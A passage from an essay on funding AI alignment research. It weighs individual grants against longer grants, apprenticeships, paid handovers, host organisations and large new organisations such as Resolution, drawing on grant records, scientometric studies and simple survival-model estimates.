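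Other funders could add more cases. The ARM Fund scores applications on the same scale, with a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. Evaluators at Lightcone Commons rank projects by priority, so its records could show who narrowly missed out, and it hopes to hold a round every three months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes how much it recommends for each successful applicant, which doesn't help identify the unsuccessful ones.

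*ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog Astral Codex Ten received 654 applications to its grants programme and awarded 42 grants. The programme rejected some good ideas because of conflicts of interest or a lack of money. Those applicants might be a fairer comparison group for the grantees than people whose ideas the evaluators thought were weak, but the programme covers many subjects, so probably only a few of them had an alignment agenda.

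No grant database records whether anyone else continued an agenda. To find out, someone would have to read the later work on each agenda and judge who was choosing the problems. For a theory like Kosoy's, that reader might need to be an expert who understands the mathematics but has never worked with her.

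## What individual grants achieve, and terms that could help an agenda outlast its author

Nobody has yet run a study that could show whether individual grants make agendas depend on one person, but funders still have to decide whether to make such grants, and on what terms. If the grants pay for good work that no group would have done, ending them could be a mistake even if many of the agendas stop when the people who started them move on.

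### Backing people for years

The most encouraging evidence for funding people comes from American biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private charity, pays selected scientists to follow their own ideas while they stay at their universities. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares these scientists with similarly accomplished ones who relied on NIH grants. An HHMI appointment lasted five years, the first review was lenient, and anyone HHMI dropped got two more years of support while looking for other money. NIH mostly funded projects that scientists had to describe in advance, and was much less forgiving when they failed.

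HHMI's scientists published about 40% more papers than the comparison predicted, and about twice as many in the top 1% by citations. They also published about a third more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The increase in both top papers and flops suggests that they were taking bigger risks. HHMI may also have been good at spotting people who were about to do their best work, which no statistical adjustment can fully rule out.

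An LTFF stipend resembles an HHMI appointment in that the funder chooses a person, but the two have little else in common. HHMI's scientists already had laboratories, students and university posts, and they had years to recover from a failed idea. A researcher who must apply for more money after five months is closer to the NIH scientists, but with a much earlier deadline. The LTFF's 2021 grant to Wentworth was close to HHMI's approach in spirit, but not in length. The HHMI results therefore support long grants more than the short ones most independent researchers received.

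### Whether small teams have newer ideas

People who favour small grants often cite Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*. They analysed more than 40 million papers, as well as patents and software. They called a paper disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without citing the work it built on. The score is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

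F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Nearly two-thirds of the overall difference remained among papers by the same author in teams of different sizes.

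The score depends too heavily on how many references a paper has for this to be a good reason to pay people to work alone. Suppose that ten later papers cite only the new paper, five cite it with its references, and five cite only the references. The score is (10 − 5)/20, or 0.25. Suppose instead that the author had also cited a popular textbook, and that three of the first ten papers and 80 papers on other subjects cite it too. The score falls to (7 − 8)/100, or −0.01, although the paper's ideas are the same.

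Larger teams cite more references, so they tend to get lower disruption scores. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) randomly deleted references until papers by teams of every size had similar numbers of them. Disruption then rose with team size. They also proposed a new measure that calculates the score against each reference separately and averages the results. The average score rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

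Huang and Xie tested the new measure by checking whether it ranked celebrated papers, such as those that won Nobel Prizes, above ordinary ones. It did so in 94 to 98% of random pairs, depending on the award, compared with 26 to 79% for the old score. This is convincing evidence against the old score, but it's less clear that large teams are more disruptive. A paper with many more citations than its references tends to do well on the new measure, and most celebrated papers are highly cited, so the measure may partly reward popularity. Huang and Xie also don't claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive.

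Neither result is a reliable basis for choosing between funding individuals and groups. An independent researcher can write papers with other people. The pattern that Wu and colleagues found also didn't hold consistently in computing, where much of the best work appears at conferences that their data left out. They also found that small teams with government funding were no more disruptive than large ones, though this finding uses the old score too. They suggested that this might be because reviewers are cautious or because researchers feel bound by the plans they proposed.

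They also found, without relying on that score, that papers by one or two people tended to attract attention much later than papers by teams of ten. If the same is true of alignment, people may not want to continue a lone researcher's agenda until years after the grant has ended.

### What 23 early grants produced

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Nuño Sempere, 2021) looked for the results of grants from two early LTFF rounds. Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, and compared what he found with what the grant had been expected to achieve. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. The other 23 were worth $803,650.

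| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven grants met or beat expectations, making up 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. The success rate by number would be 48% if all six grants that Sempere couldn't judge had failed, and 74% if they had all succeeded. Sempere gave a figure of 30 to 40%, presumably using a stricter standard. He found this disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

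The grants without enough information averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest, so they account for more than a third of the money. Sempere at first took a lack of public results as a sign of failure. When he followed up some of these grants, he found that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. That may be good enough for a grantee who wanted to learn something, but it makes the research difficult or impossible for others to continue.

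This is a reasonable record for such small sums, though it is based on one person's quick judgements, with no comparison group. Some of the grants weren't for research, such as $39,000 for Robert Miles's videos and $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. People who had already done similar work seemed to do much better. A fund that wanted a higher success rate could favour experienced applicants, but it would then support fewer newcomers who might continue somebody else's agenda.

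### The LTFF's case for itself

The LTFF argued that other funders wouldn't make most of these grants. In late 2024, one of its managers wrote that many other funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, accepted applications only at certain times, or supported only a narrow range of established subjects. Other funders might take 6 to 24 months to start supporting a new area. The LTFF would read any application with a plausible case for improving the long-term future.

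The manager also wanted some safety researchers to be independent of AI companies. Companies' own teams do much of the technical work, and people who hope to join them may be reluctant to criticise the companies. An independent researcher can object more freely, at least if they don't want a job at one later. But the manager acknowledged that the experience of living on an individual grant could often be "quite poor", and that newcomers would probably benefit a lot from a mentor and an organisation around them.

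This was an appeal for donations, so it put the fund in a good light. Its claim that replacements were unreliable had some support, since people had discussed closing the LTFF in January 2022 and many of the projects that might have replaced it never appeared. By the time the LTFF closed, there were more alternatives. According to *Closing the LTFF*, some of the fund's managers planned to continue making grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons. EA Funds hired Lowe Lundin to run the successor fund full-time, which might make decisions faster and less dependent on volunteers' spare time. It is too early to know whether these funders will support unusual agendas as willingly as the LTFF did.

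### Whether funding discourages ambition

In 2026 the interpretability researcher Dan Braun wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that jobs and funding pushed people away from ambitious alignment research. He wanted to thank those who had tried it anyway, including people whose ideas had failed. His examples of worthwhile ambitious work included agent foundations and Byrnes's research on brain-like AI, both of which have relied on individual grants.

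One commenter agreed about jobs but not about funding, which Byrnes did have. Braun replied that Byrnes could probably earn at least ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety research at an AI company. He said he hadn't meant to blame grantmakers, since any funder would find it hard to assess a project with no short-term milestones, especially if the researcher had little experience.

A grantmaker from Coefficient Giving could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for people using mathematics to seek stronger guarantees of safety, more than the LTFF gave away in its entire existence. Ambitious theory can therefore attract a lot of money, but the figure doesn't show how much goes to individuals or to people grantmakers don't already know.

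Another commenter, who had spent a lot of time around grantmaking, thought that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate the most ambitious proposals. Those people often had strong opinions and were busy with their own research. But Braun had noticed that funders in interpretability asked leading researchers for advice much less often than the researchers could have given it. If that is true of other subjects, funders could assess more unusual proposals without waiting for new experts.

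Some commenters doubted that more ambition would be good. One wasn't excited about encouraging people to take up agent foundations or the theory of deep learning, and thought LessWrong readers were already too quick to believe bold ideas. Others warned that ambition could make research worse, or that beginners needed small problems with quick feedback. They may well be right about beginners. But even an experienced researcher living on a series of six-month grants has to choose problems that will yield something by the next application, and an agenda like Kosoy's may have few of those.

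### A list of problems and a paid handover

The cheapest way to help an agenda survive is probably to pay its originator to write down what remains to be done. At the LTFF's typical rate of about $100,000 a year, a month spent on a list of open problems would cost a little over $8,000. The list should explain why each problem matters and what the originator has already tried, because a bare list would leave out the judgement that a successor most needs.

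Neel Nanda tried something like this for interpretability when he began publishing a list of 200 open problems at the end of 2022, each rated for difficulty. The list gave beginners somewhere to start, but interpretability was already growing quickly, and many of the problems needed only a small model and a few weeks. A list of open problems in infra-Bayesianism would have far fewer potential readers, and some of those readers might need months of study before they could attempt the easiest problem.

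A paid handover would go further. If the originator decided to leave, the funder would pay them and a possible successor to work together for perhaps three months, which would cost about $50,000. If the originator had a one in five chance of leaving each year, the average cost would be only about $10,000 a year.

No alignment funder seems to have tried this with an individual. HHMI gave two years of support to scientists it dropped, and Open Philanthropy sometimes gave organisations exit grants. These show that funders will pay for a gradual ending, but both were meant to help the recipient find other money. A handover also needs a successor who is interested at the right moment. The originator may be starting a new job in two weeks, or may have lost faith in the agenda and be poorly suited to recruiting someone to it. Agreeing on the handover in the original grant would help with the short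 notice, but not with the loss of faith.

### Longer grants

Longer grants cost no more per year, but they make it harder for the funder to stop when the work disappoints. Of the 17 grants Sempere could judge, six fell short of expectations. If a fund gave ten people $100,000 a year for two years and the same proportion disappointed, it would spend about $350,000 on second years it might regret. The real loss would probably be smaller, because after one year a funder often can't tell whether a theoretical agenda is failing or just slow.

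A rolling grant would be a compromise. Each year, the funder would decide whether to add another year, so the researcher would always have at least 12 months' notice. Kosoy's two-year stipend is the closest example from the four originators. HHMI's results suggest that researchers given generous notice can do very good research, though its scientists had already proved themselves.

In the survival model, if a researcher has a 20% chance of leaving each year, an apprentice with a 30% chance of taking over would reduce the agenda's yearly chance of ending from 20% to 14%. A longer grant would be just as good for survival if it reduced the researcher's own yearly chance of leaving to 14%, and it wouldn't require a second salary.

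### Paying an apprentice

A funder with enough money for two stipends could give the second to an apprentice or to another lone researcher with a separate agenda. If each person has a 20% chance of leaving each year, the model gives these results.

| How the funder spends two stipends | Agendas alive after five years, on average | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Two lone researchers with separate agendas | 0.66 | 0.21 |
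| One agenda, with an apprentice who has a 30% chance of continuing it | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| One agenda, with an apprentice who has a 60% chance of continuing it | 0.66 | 0.43 |

Over five years, funding an apprentice is better for survival than funding two lone researchers only if the apprentice's chance of continuing the agenda is above about 60%. Over ten years, the two options are almost equal when that chance is 30%. Two lone researchers have an early advantage because there are two agendas to lose, but it shrinks over time, while an apprentice offers protection whenever a researcher leaves. A funder who expects the important decisions about AI within five years should therefore be less willing to pay for apprentices than one planning for decades.

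The result also depends on the second agenda being as valuable as the first. If it is worth less than about 44% as much, an apprentice with a 30% chance of continuing the first agenda is the better choice, even over five years. The second agenda may often be worth that little when a funder is already convinced by one originator and would have to search for another.

These calculations assume that the stipends are equal, that the apprentice is ready to take over at once, and that every successor gets an apprentice of their own. They also leave out the value of research the apprentice does before taking over, which understates the benefit of funding one. Assuming immediate readiness overstates the benefit, since the chance of the agenda lasting five years would fall from 0.47 to 0.41 if the apprentice took two years to learn the work. Funding an apprentice also costs slightly more in the long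 run, because an agenda that survives still needs two stipends.

The few trials have had mixed results. Arthur Conmy kept working on Nanda's subject after his grant, while David Udell doesn't seem to have stayed with shard theory. Neither grant was meant to produce a successor, though. A funder who wanted one would have to fund the researcher for longer, and would probably do best to choose someone who had already spent a few months with the agenda's originator in a mentoring programme.

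### A post at an existing organisation

Byrnes's move to Astera is the best example of a host organisation sparing a researcher from repeated grant applications. As the employer, the host also handles insurance, taxes and administration, though it may charge a funder for overheads.

The main drawback for the researcher is some loss of independence. A host can lose confidence in the work, as MIRI's leaders did in agent foundations, and an AI company may want a new employee to work on something else. A funder could protect the agenda as well as the researcher by giving the host several years of money on the condition that it advertise for a replacement if the researcher left. NIH has a similar arrangement with universities. A grant like this would work only if the host cared enough about the agenda to look for a good candidate, and if good candidates existed.

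### A new organisation

Soon after he started Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn argued for a more ambitious solution. He wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, or $0.5 million to $1.5 million for a full group. He thought alignment had perhaps 2 to 20 times as many capable people as jobs, depending on the standard. In his view, independent research was only a temporary answer for a small number of them. People with families or established careers were unlikely to take the risk, and most people preferred working with others.

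Hobbhahn acknowledged that he was biased, having just founded an organisation, and that his estimate of the talent gap had no solid method behind it. He argued that a new group could spend its first year replicating other people's work or extending an existing agenda, and develop its own ideas later. This was his reply to critics who said the field needed better agendas before more organisations. It matters for continuity because such groups would give agendas several people who could continue them, at least for a year. He also suggested that two to five people could start with a trial of about six months and disband if it didn't work, which is hardly more of a commitment than a few individual grants.

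He expected an organisation's failure to do little harm because its staff could join another. But their agenda could still end. An organisation can also depend on one person if its founder chooses all the problems, as Dana did in the hypothetical group of nine researchers.

One of the agendas Hobbhahn would have supported was Jesse Hoogland's work on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that may help explain how neural networks develop during training. Hobbhahn said he would have given it at least $500,000 for a year. Hoogland went on to help lead Timaeus, a non-profit that studies the subject, and in June 2026 he and several colleagues joined a much larger organisation.

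### Resolution

That organisation is Resolution, which launched as Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, one of the originators of debate, leads it. The founders come mainly from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, and include Jacob Pfau. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician, had already given up a permanent university post to lead research at Timaeus. Resolution hopes to employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

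Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is more than four times what the LTFF gave away in its lifetime. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the grant to early July. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the remaining $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation, not much longer than a typical LTFF applicant waited for a stipend.

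Resolution's founders think that a single organisation can find connections between agendas that would otherwise develop separately. For example, singular learning theory might show when to intervene in a model's training, and debate might show what behaviour to encourage. If small groups shared ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrived within a few years, they would have few chances to make these connections. Researchers who learn each other's agendas by working together might also be able to continue them.

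Each research area will have a director with a lot of freedom to choose its direction and hire its staff. This should preserve some of the independence that Wentworth valued in working alone. But the founders say the final list of research areas will depend on which directors join, so an area could still depend on its director. A large budget makes it easier to hire a replacement, but a suitable one may not exist.

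The founders also plan to use AI to do much more of their research. They expect it to help with proofs and experiments first, because AI systems still lack the best researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. If they are right, AI could soon do much of the work that an originator now gives to assistants, but somebody would still need to choose the agenda's problems. The founders hope to record how experts make these choices so that models can learn from them. If that worked, it could preserve some of the knowledge that even a good list of open problems leaves out.

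Resolution may make succession harder elsewhere. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders admit that this could leave those people with fewer opportunities. The founders also expect Resolution to compete for experienced researchers who might otherwise start organisations. Some of its staff came from the team that ran the Alignment Project, which may help explain why the Institute doesn't expect to repeat the project in 2026. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, so if it changed its mind, several agendas could be affected at once.

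Grants this large are becoming more common. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that most of the funder's grants of more than $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks came that year. Coefficient Giving also launched Project Tailwind to find people who could start new organisations. It says that staff time is the main limit on its work, so it has a strong reason to prefer one large grant to a hundred small ones.

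A large organisation could make some of those small grants itself. Resolution has a small budget for funding other people's research, and its founders have suggested that the field needs something like postdoctoral posts for younger researchers with their own agendas. If it spent 1% of its guaranteed money on such posts, it could fund about 11 years of one person's work at the LTFF's rates, enough to give five people two years each.
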